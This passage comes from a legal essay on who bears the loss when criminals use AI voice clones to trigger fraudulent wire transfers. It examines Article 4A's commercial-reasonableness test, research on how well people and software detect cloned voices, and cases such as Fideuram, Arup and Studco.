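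Comerica lost in the Eastern District of Michigan because it had the burden of proof and offered no useful evidence of how a bank dealing fairly would have responded. Its expert had no experience with online wire transfers or phishing. A bank with better evidence might have won on the same facts. The court did not hold that banks had to run fraud-monitoring software, and Experi-Metal's expert could not show that banks of Comerica's size were using it in January 2009.

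Courts also disagree about what fair dealing means. The Michigan judge asked whether the bank had met industry standards and whether those standards were designed to produce fair dealing. The Eighth Circuit refused to use that test, partly because critics thought it confused fairness with carefulness. The official comments also distinguish the two, so a bank can be careless without being unfair. Failing to notice 90 strange wires looks more like carelessness, which makes the *Experi-Metal* result harder to defend.

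The Eighth Circuit asked instead whether the bank had carried out its procedure as both sides would reasonably expect. If software does all the checking, this test leaves little to examine. Choice knew that bank employees saw its orders only after the software had approved them, and that their job was to route the money. The $440,000 wire was not Choice's largest, and its memo line, which mentioned equipment, was not odd enough to require a call. Under this test, good faith would probably matter more in Case A, where an employee has to listen to a caller and decide whether to proceed. The employee might, for example, notice something wrong and send the money anyway.

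### The regulators' guidance and current practice

In all three cases, the courts judged the bank's procedure by the customer's payments and by banking practice at the time of the theft. Ocean Bank's lack of tokens counted against it because they were common enough in New England by May 2009. Experi-Metal could not prove that fraud monitoring was common enough in January 2009 to count against its bank. A ruling that a procedure was reasonable in 2009 is therefore poor evidence that it would be reasonable in 2026.

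Much of the evidence of current practice comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US regulators that sets common principles for examining banks. In its 2005 guidance on internet banking, the council divided proofs of identity into something the user knows, such as a password, something the user has, such as a card, and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. It considered any one of these alone inadequate for high-risk transactions.

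Judges have given the FFIEC guidance different weight. In *Choice Escrow* both sides accepted that it set the relevant standards, and the Eighth Circuit used it as its main authority on what similar banks were doing. In *Experi-Metal* the judge treated the security measures in the FFIEC's handbook as optional for business customers. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that Ocean Bank lost even though its authentication technology fully complied with the 2005 guidance. The bank had bought adequate software but configured it badly.

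The current version is the FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, issued in August 2021. It replaced the 2005 guidance and a 2011 supplement. The OCC's *Information Security* (2021), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced it to those banks' chief executives. The new guidance goes further than the old by considering a single proof of identity inadequate for high-risk transactions even when the bank adds other layers of security. It recommends multifactor authentication, which requires at least two different types of proof, or controls of equivalent strength. Whether a transaction is high-risk can depend on its size, whether the bank can reverse it and how likely fraud is, so a $200,000 wire should count as high-risk.

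The 2021 guidance also covers call centers, where criminals often talk staff into resetting a customer's password. Its suggested checks for resets include:

- a one-time code sent to a device already on file
- a code from an authenticator app
- voice recognition
- a secure video chat
- a callback to a phone number already on file

It also advises banks to have controls for changes to phone numbers on file, since a callback to a number the criminal has just supplied can't confirm that the customer made the request. For business customers, it lists dual control and automatic transaction alerts.

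The guidance sets no compliance standard and imposes no new requirements. It also does not fit Case A exactly, because it mainly covers internet and mobile banking, and its call-center list deals with resetting logins, not ordering payments. A judge would have to reason by analogy, though it would be odd to require less proof from a caller ordering a $200,000 payment than from one resetting a password. The statute also refers to what similar banks generally do, which may differ from what their regulators recommend.

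### Telephone orders and recent rulings

As of late 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable against a cloned voice. Emem (2025) reports in *US Banks Sued After Artificial Intelligence Sparks $20,000 Fraudulent Transfer* that Gary Cunningham, a 76-year-old Texan, is suing two banks without a lawyer. Criminals reportedly hacked his email while he was traveling and cloned his voice to persuade his accountant to send $20,000 to the wrong account. The court may never decide whether the bank's procedure was reasonable. If the accountant had authority to make the payment, the order was Cunningham's own, as in Case B, and the bank doesn't need to defend its procedure.

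Recent rulings on other unauthorized transfers have mostly favored banks, including those against Hegira and the orchard company. In *Niram, Inc. v. Sterling National Bank* (Southern District of New York, 2023), the bank defeated a claim for more than $8.5 million in wires that followed an online "spoofing" attack.

The ABA Banking Journal's account of the July 2026 *Hegira* ruling suggests that a customer's success can depend on how it frames its claim. Hegira relied on monitoring that it had never agreed to as a security procedure. Patco instead used the missing reviews to show that its existing procedure was inadequate. A customer in Hegira's position might do better by arguing that the agreed login and approval steps were unreasonable without monitoring.

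Experi-Metal's paperwork with Comerica gives two examples of terms for telephone orders. One form, for use when the online service was down, let the company choose whether the bank had to call back to confirm an order, and the company did not ask for callbacks. A later form required the caller to give a PIN and Comerica to confirm any order above $250,000. Under the later form, the $200,000 order in Case A would need only a PIN.

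Whether a judge would accept such terms depends on the company. Suppose it usually sends ten wires a month of $5,000 to $40,000, all online and to suppliers it has paid before. A phone order for $200,000 to a new payee would be as unusual for it as the stolen payments were for Patco, and a procedure that treats that order like one for $5,000 looks weak. If the company regularly phones in $200,000 wires and has told the bank it needs them sent quickly, the same procedure is easier to defend.

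Suppose the bank had offered to call back on every phone order, and the company refused because its finance director was often traveling. The company bears the loss if it agreed in writing to bear the risk, the callback would have been reasonable for it, and the bank followed the remaining steps in good faith. Without that written agreement, the bank cannot use the rule on refused procedures. It can still cite the refusal as evidence of the company's wishes and of the alternatives the bank offered, but the judge would have to decide whether a PIN alone was reasonable for this company.

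## Does the "commercially reasonable" test survive voice cloning?

A bank that accepts payment orders by phone may rely partly on the caller's voice. An employee may recognize it, or software may compare it with a stored sample (voice biometrics). Both methods depend on voices being hard to copy. Article 4A still permits them, and since June 3, 2026, New York's version has listed sounds and biometrics among the tools a security procedure may use.

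### What the 2022 amendments changed

The new wording comes from the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* (2022), a model text for states to enact. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025) prints New York's old and new definitions together.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure may use | Codes, identifying words or numbers, encryption, callbacks "or similar security devices" | The same, plus symbols, sounds and biometrics |
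| What is not a security procedure by itself | Comparing a signature with a specimen | The same, plus requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number |
| Who may have obligations under it | Not stated | The bank or the customer |

Because the definition lists "biometrics", voice matching can count as a security procedure, but a judge still has to find the procedure commercially reasonable. The drafters seem to have meant little by the addition. Their official comments, which the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) reprints, attribute the changes to this definition to clarification and "medium neutrality", meaning that the rules should not favor paper over other ways of communicating. The old list was open-ended, so a bank in a state that keeps it can also use voice biometrics.

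The change about phone numbers and addresses matters more. The drafters explained that an order can appear to come from a number or address that the sender never used, although a known number may still be useful alongside other checks. If the agreed procedure is only to recognize the customer's number, the bank therefore has no security procedure. It cannot charge the customer for an unauthorized order, and the judge does not consider the four factors in section 4A-202(c). A written waiver probably would not help the bank either, because the rule on refused procedures protects a bank only if it followed a "security procedure" the customer chose.

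Signatures and phone numbers are easy to fake, and neither is enough by itself to meet the definition. Voices are now easy to fake too, but the definition doesn't exclude them. A company could argue that an employee who recognizes a voice is doing much the same thing as one who compares signatures. That argument is harder to make against voice-recognition software because the definition now names biometrics, so the dispute would be about whether the software was commercially reasonable.

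New York joined 32 other states and the District of Columbia in enacting the amendments, according to a law firm briefing, Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025). That left 17 states without them in December 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Security procedure*, in force since January 2025, and the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 62A.4A-201*, amended in 2023, have the same wording as New York's law on sounds, biometrics and phone numbers. Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026), also a law firm's note, says that New York did not adopt the official comments, though judges will probably find them persuasive, and that few rulings interpret the amendments.

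### How often do people accept a cloned voice?

The best evidence on whether a bank employee might notice a cloned voice comes from experiments with ordinary listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners were not told that some voices were artificial, which put them in roughly the position of an unsuspecting employee. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

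A separate group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger experiment on newer clones, found lower numbers. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners took a clone for the real speaker 59% of the time, but they matched two genuine recordings of one person only 69% of the time. They also judged two different people to be the same person 26% of the time. The task was probably harder because the different speakers shared a sex, an age group and a regional or ethnic accent.

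Recognizing an unfamiliar voice was a weak check even before cloning. In nearly four-fifths of the judgments, the listener could not name the speaker, like a call-center employee who has never met the customer. An employee who did as well as these listeners would reject the real finance director about three times in ten and accept a stranger with a similar background about one time in four.

Warning bank employees about voice clones could also lead them to refuse more orders from genuine customers. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online game judged real clips and fakes from 138 speech generators. They caught 71% of the fakes, almost the same share as in a 2021 version of the game with older fakes, but only 61% of those from commercial tools. Their accuracy on real speech fell from 73% in the 2021 version to 64%, apparently because players had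 become more suspicious of every voice.

Suspicion may not be growing everywhere. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners leaned toward labeling clones as human. Practice helps only a little. Players who were told the right answer after every clip improved from 67% to 71% and leveled off after about 20 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling AI voices from real ones.

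### How well does software do?

Voice biometrics software scores how closely a caller's voice matches the customer's stored sample, and the bank chooses the score a caller must reach. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, made with three cloning programs. The threshold was strict, so the system should have accepted the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program.

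The researchers tested a research model, not a bank's product, although the paper's abstract refers to commercial systems. They also had 20 minutes of speech from each person, which a criminal may not have for a private individual but could easily find for an executive who gives talks. Still, the method is inherently vulnerable to cloning, because the software measures how similar two voices are and a clone is made to sound like the original.

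A bank can add a detector, separate software that looks for signs of artificial speech. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real speech it wrongly flags. A rate of 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. The best detectors do very well on a set of 14 public tests. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports 1.5% for its own system and between 1.6% and 2.3% for three leading competitors. *VeriSpoof* (2026) reports 2.1%, which placed it third out of 28 systems.

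Detectors perform worse on unfamiliar fakes. Hong and colleagues' detector had an error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the programs it was trained on, but 24.84% on a small set that included fakes from eight other systems. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected fakes of public figures from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. Most of the eleven public detectors they tried had error rates below 8% on a standard laboratory test, but all eleven had rates between 40% and 50% on the new collection. Training one design on different data lowered the rate to 27.65% at best.

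Those eleven detectors were not the strongest available, and newer ones do better. *VeriSpoof* reports an error rate of about 4% on a second group of 16 tests, compared with about 10% for the best rival with public code weights. That 4% comes from using one threshold for all the tests. Choosing the ideal threshold for each test would have given an average of 1.65%, but a bank can't do that because it has to set its threshold before it knows which fakes it will face. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detection company, the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time on audio that circulated in 2024.

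The test closest to Case A comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people played genuine customers and fraudsters in calls to a call center, using a range of phones and ten speech generators. With the detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of real callers, the system with the best overall results caught 88% or 76% of the clones, depending on how the artificial audio reached the call.

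Even an 88% detection rate is less useful than it sounds, because clones are rare. Goldstein and Sattar say, without citing a source, that roughly one in 750 banking calls is flagged as potentially fraudulent. If every one of those calls were a clone, which surely overstates the problem, there would be 100 clones in 75,000 calls. The detector would catch between 76 and 88 of them and also flag 749 genuine customers, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. A bank could not refuse every payment that triggered an alert, so it would need another way to check the caller and would rely mainly on that check.

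*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that a detector's average score is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can look for the conditions in which the detector does worst. The paper recommends using detectors only as one signal among several when the stakes are high.

### Why the test can adapt without new law

The drafters expected technology to change and instructed judges, in their comments, to assess a procedure as of the time the bank processed the order, not when the customer agreed to it. A procedure that was once reasonable "might become unreasonable as technologies emerge, prevailing practices change" or the bank learns more about its customer. Courts can therefore take voice cloning into account without new legislation. A 2019 contract that made voice biometrics the only check on phone orders would not protect the bank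 today just because that check was sensible in 2019.

If the bank in Case A relied only on voice biometrics, the company would cite the experiments above and the federal guidance that a single proof of identity is inadequate for high-risk transactions. The bank would reply that the statute names biometrics and that the same guidance suggests voice recognition as a check before resetting a password. It would also cite the drafters' view that fraud-detection software is not unreasonable merely because it misses some fraud. The company has the better argument, because accepting roughly half of the clones is different from missing some fraud, especially when the order is for $200,000 and the payee is new.

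A bank that uses a voice match as one check among several is in a much stronger position. Under the comments, a judge should consider the whole procedure, including the customer's obligations. The judge would then ask whether the other checks, such as a PIN and a callback, were good enough, and voice cloning would hardly matter.

The comments also clarify what good faith requires, but this helps customers only a little. A bank has no duty to investigate suspicious activity unless it agreed to do so. But a bank that learns a customer is a victim of identity fraud might not be acting in good faith if it accepts another order without some assurance that the customer has fixed the problem. A company that discovers someone is imitating its finance director should therefore tell its bank at once.

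### Where the test falls short

One weakness of the test is that a judge has to consider what similar banks generally do, and they may all be slow to change. If most banks of a certain size still accept phone orders based on a voice match, that counts in favor of a bank that does the same. There is little public evidence about what banks have changed. Goldstein and Sattar write that banks are "exploring" detectors, usually as one layer among several, and are analyzing the caller's voice together with the caller's behavior and the details of the transaction, but they name no bank. A company in Case A would probably need an expert who knows what other banks do, as Patco had.

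The comments partly deal with this problem. They say that a procedure should fail if it does not meet "prevailing standards of good banking practice", and the word "good" lets a judge reject a procedure that is common but poor. But they also expect less of a small rural bank than of a large one in a financial center. That made sense when better security meant expensive equipment, but a criminal with a voice clone can choose to call the smaller bank.

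Courts also apply the test years after a theft. The First Circuit ruled on the *Patco* thefts three years after they happened, and the Eighth Circuit decided *Choice Escrow* four years after the theft. On that timetable, a theft in late 2026 would lead to a ruling in about 2030, based on what voice software could do in 2026. The drafters hoped for predictable rulings, but rulings are hard to predict when a check's reliability depends on the latest cloning software. Banks can still predict that a procedure relying on the voice alone will get harder to defend each year.

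Under the rule on refused procedures, a company that turned down callbacks in favor of voice biometrics and accepted the risk in writing would normally bear the loss from a voice clone, however badly the software performed.

Older refusals may not bind the customer. The drafters describe this rule as applying to an "informed customer" and say the bank must have made the customer aware of the risk. A company that refused callbacks before convincing voice clones were cheap was hardly aware of this one. But the statute mentions only the offer, the refusal and the written agreement, so a judge who read it literally would not ask what the company knew. A bank that wants to rely on an old refusal should still explain voice cloning to the customer and offer callbacks again.

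Finally, the test applies only when nobody with authority ordered the payment. In Case B the clerk had authority and ordered it, so the quality of the bank's procedure makes no difference.

### Is a podcast "a source controlled by the customer"?

Suppose the bank in Case A has shown that its procedure was reasonable and that it followed the procedure in good faith. The company can still recover under section 4A-203, but it must prove, among other things, that no information that helped the criminal breach the procedure came from "a source controlled by the customer". Suppose also that the criminal cloned the finance director's voice from a podcast she hosts on the company's website.

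The bank argues that the company controls the source because it made the recording, published it and could take it down, and that the recording helped the criminal pass the voice check. Fault is irrelevant under section 4A-203, so the company can't defend itself by showing that many careful companies have podcasts.

The company would argue that the drafters made it responsible for leaks because it can guard its codes, but it cannot guard a voice that its finance director uses in every meeting and phone call. On this view, the rule covers only information that the company was supposed to keep from outsiders, and nothing has leaked when a criminal listens to a public podcast. However, section 4A-203 does not expressly require the information to be secret.

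No court appears to have chosen between the bank's reading and the company's. The bank's fits the words better, but the company's fits the purpose better and seems preferable, because putting the loss on the customer makes little sense when the customer could have avoided it only by keeping its executives from ever speaking in public.

Winning that argument might not be enough, because the company has the burden of proof. The director's voice may also be in a conference organizer's video, a radio interview, her voicemail greeting and the bank's own recordings of her calls. The company clearly does not control the first two, but it probably controls the greeting. Unless the police find the criminal's files, the company will struggle to show which recording the criminal used.

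But the podcast question will rarely decide a case. If a public recording is enough to pass the bank's check, that is good evidence that the check was not commercially reasonable. If it was not, the bank loses under section 4A-202(b), wherever the recording came from. If the procedure also required a PIN, the company has to account for the PIN however the judge decides the podcast question.

The question matters most when the company refused a better procedure and agreed in writing to a voice check, because the law then treats that check as reasonable. It could also matter if voice checks were still standard at similar banks when the theft happened.

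### Four ways to check the same order

No published trial appears to test the main alternatives to a voice check against the same impostor, but we can work out what the criminal in Case A would need to get past each one. The table assumes that the bank uses only the check named and follows it properly.

| Check | What a cloned voice achieves | What else the criminal needs | Who probably bears the loss if it fails |
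|---|---|---|---|
| Voice biometrics | Often passes the check | Nothing, if there is no other check | The bank, unless the company had refused something better |
| Callback to a number on file | Nothing, if the real director answers | Control of the phone line or of the number on file | The company, unless it proves that the breach did not come from its side |
| Approval on a registered device | Nothing directly | The device, a newly registered device or a deceived user | The company if its user or device was the weak point, the bank if it registered the wrong device |
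| Dual approval by two employees | Nothing directly | Two logins, or a way to turn the second approval off | Usually the company |

Adding a clone detector improves voice biometrics but does not make it reliable. In Hong and colleagues' test, clones passed the voice match between 43% and 83% of the time. In Microsoft's test, clones got past the detector between 12% and 24% of the time. If a bank's system had both sets of error rates and they were independent, between 5% and 20% of clones would pass both checks. This is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different languages and recordings. The real figure could also be higher, because a clone good enough to fool one program may be more likely to fool the other. A criminal can also try several banks, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

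A callback is stronger because the bank chooses whom to phone. The new wording on phone numbers does not weaken it. A criminal who fakes the company's caller ID still cannot answer when the bank dials that number. To receive the callback, the criminal has to take over the line or get the bank to change the number in its records, as happened in *Rodriguez*. Cloning then removes the last safeguard, because the person who answers will sound right. Callbacks also take staff time and work only if somebody picks up. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which about 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, though a company's finance office is presumably more likely to answer.

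If customers approve payments on a registered device, the bank does not have to rely on a voice. In a well-designed system, the bank sends the payee and the amount to a phone or token that holds a secret cryptographic key. When the user approves the payment, the device produces a code that is valid only for that payee and amount. A cloned voice cannot produce the code, and a thief who steals it cannot use it for a different payment. The token in *Experi-Metal* gave weaker protection, because one stolen login was enough for more than 90 wires.

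Device-based approval is weakest when a device is replaced. People lose their phones, and if a bank will register a new one for anyone who sounds like the finance director, its security depends on her voice again. A bank should therefore make replacing a device at least as hard as approving a payment.

Dual approval works well in Case A because the second employee would see a $200,000 order that nobody at the company had placed. It is harder for a small business to use, as Choice Escrow found, and it protects nobody if an impostor can switch it off, as someone did at Hegira. It also gives the criminal a reason to call the second employee instead of the bank and ask for quick approval in the finance director's voice.

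## Who pays when a company's own employee is deceived?

A criminal who phones the company rather than its bank does not have to get past the bank's security procedure. In Case B, a clerk gets a call from someone she believes is her chief executive, logs in as herself and sends $200,000 to a money mule. Because making payments is her job, the order counts as the company's own, and the bank does not have to defend its procedure.

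The company's argument that nobody authorized the clerk to pay criminals usually fails, because her authority covers making payments, and a mistake about the reason for one doesn't take it away. The company has a stronger case if she exceeded her limits. Suppose it lets her pay up to $50,000 alone and has told the bank so. The bank would struggle to claim it believed she could send $200,000 without a second approval, and the dispute would look more like Case A. If the limit appears only in the company's internal policy, the bank can answer that her login made her look fully authorized, which under agency law may be enough to bind the company.

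### Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. On February 23, 2026, its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive and asking for urgent help with a secret overseas deal. Molesini did not recognize the number, but the message's familiar tone and references convinced him. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) takes these details from a Milan court's seizure decree.

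Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from a senior lawyer. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), he knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized the voice. Two sources told Reuters that the criminals had cloned it with AI (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). The real lawyer knew nothing about this. The impostor arranged for Molesini to be asked to sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent a power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

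The criminals also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would have to carry out the payments. Posing as the company's chief executive, they told him to expect a request from Molesini for confidential transfers. When Molesini made the request, it seemed to confirm the message. Two senior people had now, in a sense, checked the payments, but both had relied on information from the same criminals. Dual approval protects a company only if the second person checks the request independently.

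Eleven payments totaling €95.18 million went out over three days. The first seven, about €52.6 million, went to Portuguese companies on February 23 and 24. The other four, €42.565 million, went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong on February 25. That day, the Portuguese bank Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious.

The final loss was probably about €39.5 million, though accounts differ. Reuters' sources said that Fideuram had recovered roughly €53 million of the €95 million and that some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), in il Giornale, puts the recovered sum at €59 million, which closes the gap, but accounts for only a little over €53 million of it. The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, do add up: €42.565 million returned from Hong Kong, €13.1 million frozen in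 Portugal and about €39.5 million gone. Williams writes for an obscure outlet, but *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*, in the national daily La Stampa, also puts the loss at €39.5 million.

Fideuram was both the victim and the payer's bank, so it had no separate bank to blame. It also has little prospect of recovering the money from the criminals. Williams reports that investigators have identified one suspect and traced at least $4,260 to an online casino account in his name, but have not yet established whether he controlled the account.

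### Arup

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million in 2024 after a video meeting faked with AI deceived an employee in Hong Kong. Il Post, which recounts the case without naming the firm, says that a message about a confidential transaction had made the employee suspicious. The employee then joined the meeting, where the head of finance appeared to confirm the request. Hong Kong police said the employee then made 15 transfers to five local accounts.

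The meeting took the place of a callback, but the criminals had arranged it. An employee who joins a meeting through someone else's link, or stays on the line while "the chief executive" transfers the call to a colleague, has not verified the request, however many familiar faces and voices appear.

Under American law, Arup's bank would not have owed it a refund, as with the company in Case B.

### Can the company get the money back quickly?

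The best chance of getting the money back is a fast recall. At Fideuram, all the money sent to Hong Kong on February 25 came back, but only about a quarter of what had gone to Portugal in the previous two days could still be frozen. The Hong Kong payments were larger on average and went much farther, but they seem to have been recovered because the alarm came on the day they were sent. This is only one case, and some banks cooperate faster than others, but it fits the FBI's experience with freezing stolen money.

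Milan prosecutors are investigating two other cloned-voice frauds in which the victims also recovered only part of the money. According to il Giornale, a manager at one bank authorized about €24 million in May 2026, and the money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller institution lost about €2 million and got some of it back from Croatia.

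An American company in Case B also usually cannot force a recall. Before it can ask for one, it has to notice the fraud, which may not happen until somebody mentions the payment to the real chief executive. This is one reason impostors insist on secrecy. A company can shorten the delay by automatically notifying the chief executive of every large payment, at an address the clerk cannot change.

### Can it recover from the payee's bank?

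American law gives the payer little claim against the payee's bank, even though that bank opened the mule's account and may have seen the money arrive under the wrong name. The leading recent ruling is the Fourth Circuit's March 2025 decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, which FindLaw publishes in full.

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel of Ohio for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received emails that appeared to come from Olympic and gave new bank details. The emails came from "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia. Nobody at Studco phoned Olympic to check. Studco sent four payments totaling $558,868.71 to "Olympic Steel Inc", using the account number in the email. The account belonged to a credit union member who thought she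 had a job assisting real estate professionals and passed the money on.

The credit union's software detected the mismatch each time and stored a warning. It produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, and no employee read the ones on Studco's payments until Studco's president called in November.

Section 4A-207 covers orders in which the name and the account number identify different people. The payee's bank may rely on the number alone unless it knows about the conflict, and it has no duty to check. The trial judge found that the credit union would have known if it had used reasonable care, and awarded Studco the full sum. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that an individual employee must actually know of the conflict when the bank makes the deposit, so an unread computer warning is not enough.

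One of the three judges, James Wynn, thought an employee might actually have known. On October 25 the account holder had tried to send two wires abroad, which triggered a sanctions alert, and the compliance manager had begun an investigation. Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. Anyone who looked at the earlier deposit reports after the alert and before those payments would have seen the warnings. But Wynn ruled against Studco because he read Article 4A as letting a payer claim a refund only from its own bank. On his reading, if the credit union had known, Studco would have had to recover from JPMorgan Chase, and Chase from the credit union. Most courts that have considered this agree with him, though the other two judges did not decide it.

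Section 4A-207 gives a company one way to shift the loss to its own bank. If the company proves that the person who received the money was not entitled to it, it doesn't have to pay for the order unless the bank proves it had warned the company that payments might go through on the account number alone. Banks normally put that warning in the account agreement, so most companies can't use this rule.

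None of this helps when the name and number match. An impostor can tell the clerk to pay "Harbor Consulting LLC" and supply that company's real account number. Fideuram's payments seem to have been like this, since they went to companies named in the instructions. The deceived company would then be left with the uncertain claims over what the payee's bank did after the money arrived.

### Should the law protect the payee's bank?

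One argument for the rule is the volume of payments. The automated clearing house handles over 33 billion transfers a year, worth more than $86 trillion, and many mismatches are harmless, such as a missing initial, a "Jr." or a surname placed first. If a bank could be liable for any mismatch it should have noticed, it might have to hold payments while someone reviewed them. *Brief in Opposition* (Bredehoft and Pratt, 2025), filed for the credit union, adds that the credit union's warnings appeared only after the software had accepted the deposits, and that it froze the account as soon as Studco called.

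The other argument is that the payer could have avoided the loss more easily. Studco dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong account number, and a phone call to Olympic would probably have exposed the fraud. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* that a call to the supposed sender usually defeats a faked email or invoice. The same is true of a cloned voice, so long as the employee dials a number already on file.

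Critics can fairly answer that only the payee's bank can see whose account it is. Studco petitioned the Supreme Court to decide when an institution should bear the loss for letting scammers use an account to take stolen money, and argued that the appeals courts disagreed (CU Times, 2025). Bredehoft and Pratt replied that the two Eleventh Circuit rulings Studco relied on were unpublished and that the banks had won both. The Supreme Court declined the case on October 6, 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025). Article 4A is state law, so Virginia's courts could still read it differently from the Fourth Circuit.

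The volume argument justifies less protection than the rule gives. It shows that a bank should not have to read every warning, but not that it should be free to ignore them all. Software that can detect a missing initial can also distinguish that from a payment of more than $100,000 addressed to a steel company but deposited in an individual's account. A credit union with $1 billion in assets can't be receiving thousands of those a day.

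The rule also rewards not looking. A bank whose staff read the warnings acquires knowledge, and with it possible liability, while one that files them unread is safe. Hardy and colleagues suggest that banks can rely on their automated systems if those are "commercially reasonable", but the Fourth Circuit attached no such condition. It held that the payee's bank has no duty to adopt reasonable routines for spotting conflicting names. (In the UK, by contrast, the payee's bank pays half of most refunds to deceived consumers.)

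### Will the company's insurance pay?

Many businesses buy crime insurance, which can cover theft by outsiders. Whether it covers Case B depends on the wording, and most disputes concern "computer fraud" clauses. These typically cover losses that result directly from the use of a computer to transfer money out of the company. Insurers argue that the clause covers hacking, and that a loss doesn't result directly from the use of a computer when a deceived employee sends the money herself.

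Courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers these losses. In *Apache v. Great American* (Fifth Circuit, 2016), a caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details. An employee insisted on a written request, and the criminals emailed a letter on fake letterhead. Another employee confirmed the change by calling the number on that letter. Apache lost about $2.4 million, and the court held that its insurance policy did not cover the loss because the email was merely incidental to a payment that Apache had authorized.

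In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (Second Circuit, 2018), an employee wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from the company's president, then a call from a supposed lawyer. The scheme was very similar to Fideuram's. The insurer had to pay because the criminals had used code to make the company's email system display the president's name and picture.

A voice-clone fraud is closer to *Apache*, because it may consist of a single phone call and does not deceive the company's computers. The company could argue that the fraud used a computer because software generated the voice. But the clause usually requires the computer to cause the transfer, and insurers would say that the clerk caused it. No American court appears to have decided this question for a cloned voice.

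Insurers now often sell separate cover for deception, which they call "social engineering" fraud, with a much lower limit than for computer fraud. Mississippi Silicon Holdings lost just over $1 million to criminals posing as a supplier. Its policy covered computer fraud up to $1 million but deception only up to $100,000, and in 2021 the Fifth Circuit held that the lower limit applied because the company's employees knew about and approved the transfers. With the same policy, the company in Case B would recover at most half of its $200,000. Some policies also pay only if the employee verified the request through a separate channel, so the company may have no cover if its clerk relied on the voice alone.

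Insurance coverage can also depend on who holds the money. RealPage, a company that makes property management software, lost clients' money after a criminal deceived one of its employees. The Fifth Circuit held in 2021 that RealPage's insurance policy did not apply because a payment processor, not RealPage, held the money. The law firm Eckert Seamans recommends asking in advance who is legally liable for funds at each stage and which of the other parties have insurance.

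### Does the supplier share the loss?

In Case B, the impostor fakes the chief executive's voice, and the company owes the payee nothing. In a common variation, the impostor clones the voice of a supplier's account manager and gives new bank details for a genuine $200,000 invoice. Paying a criminal does not normally settle a debt, so the supplier can still demand its money. Studco, for example, paid Olympic a second time.

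Judges in these disputes have tended to ask who could best have prevented the fraud, an idea they borrow from the law on checks. They are not bound by the strict rules that govern banks. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), criminals broke into the email of both buyer and seller and diverted $570,000 meant for a dozen trucks. A federal judge in Florida put the loss on the buyer, which had received conflicting payment instructions and should have phoned to ask which were right.

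The payee can bear the loss if it was careless. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a company sent a $63,000 settlement to a criminal's account. A judge in Virginia held that the company did not have to pay again, because the other side's lawyer had known that a criminal was after the money and had not warned anyone. The loss can also be split. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer buying 20 vehicles sent about $736,000 to a criminal who had broken into the seller's email. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but the Sixth Circuit called for a trial on how much each dealer's carelessness had contributed, with the loss divided accordingly.

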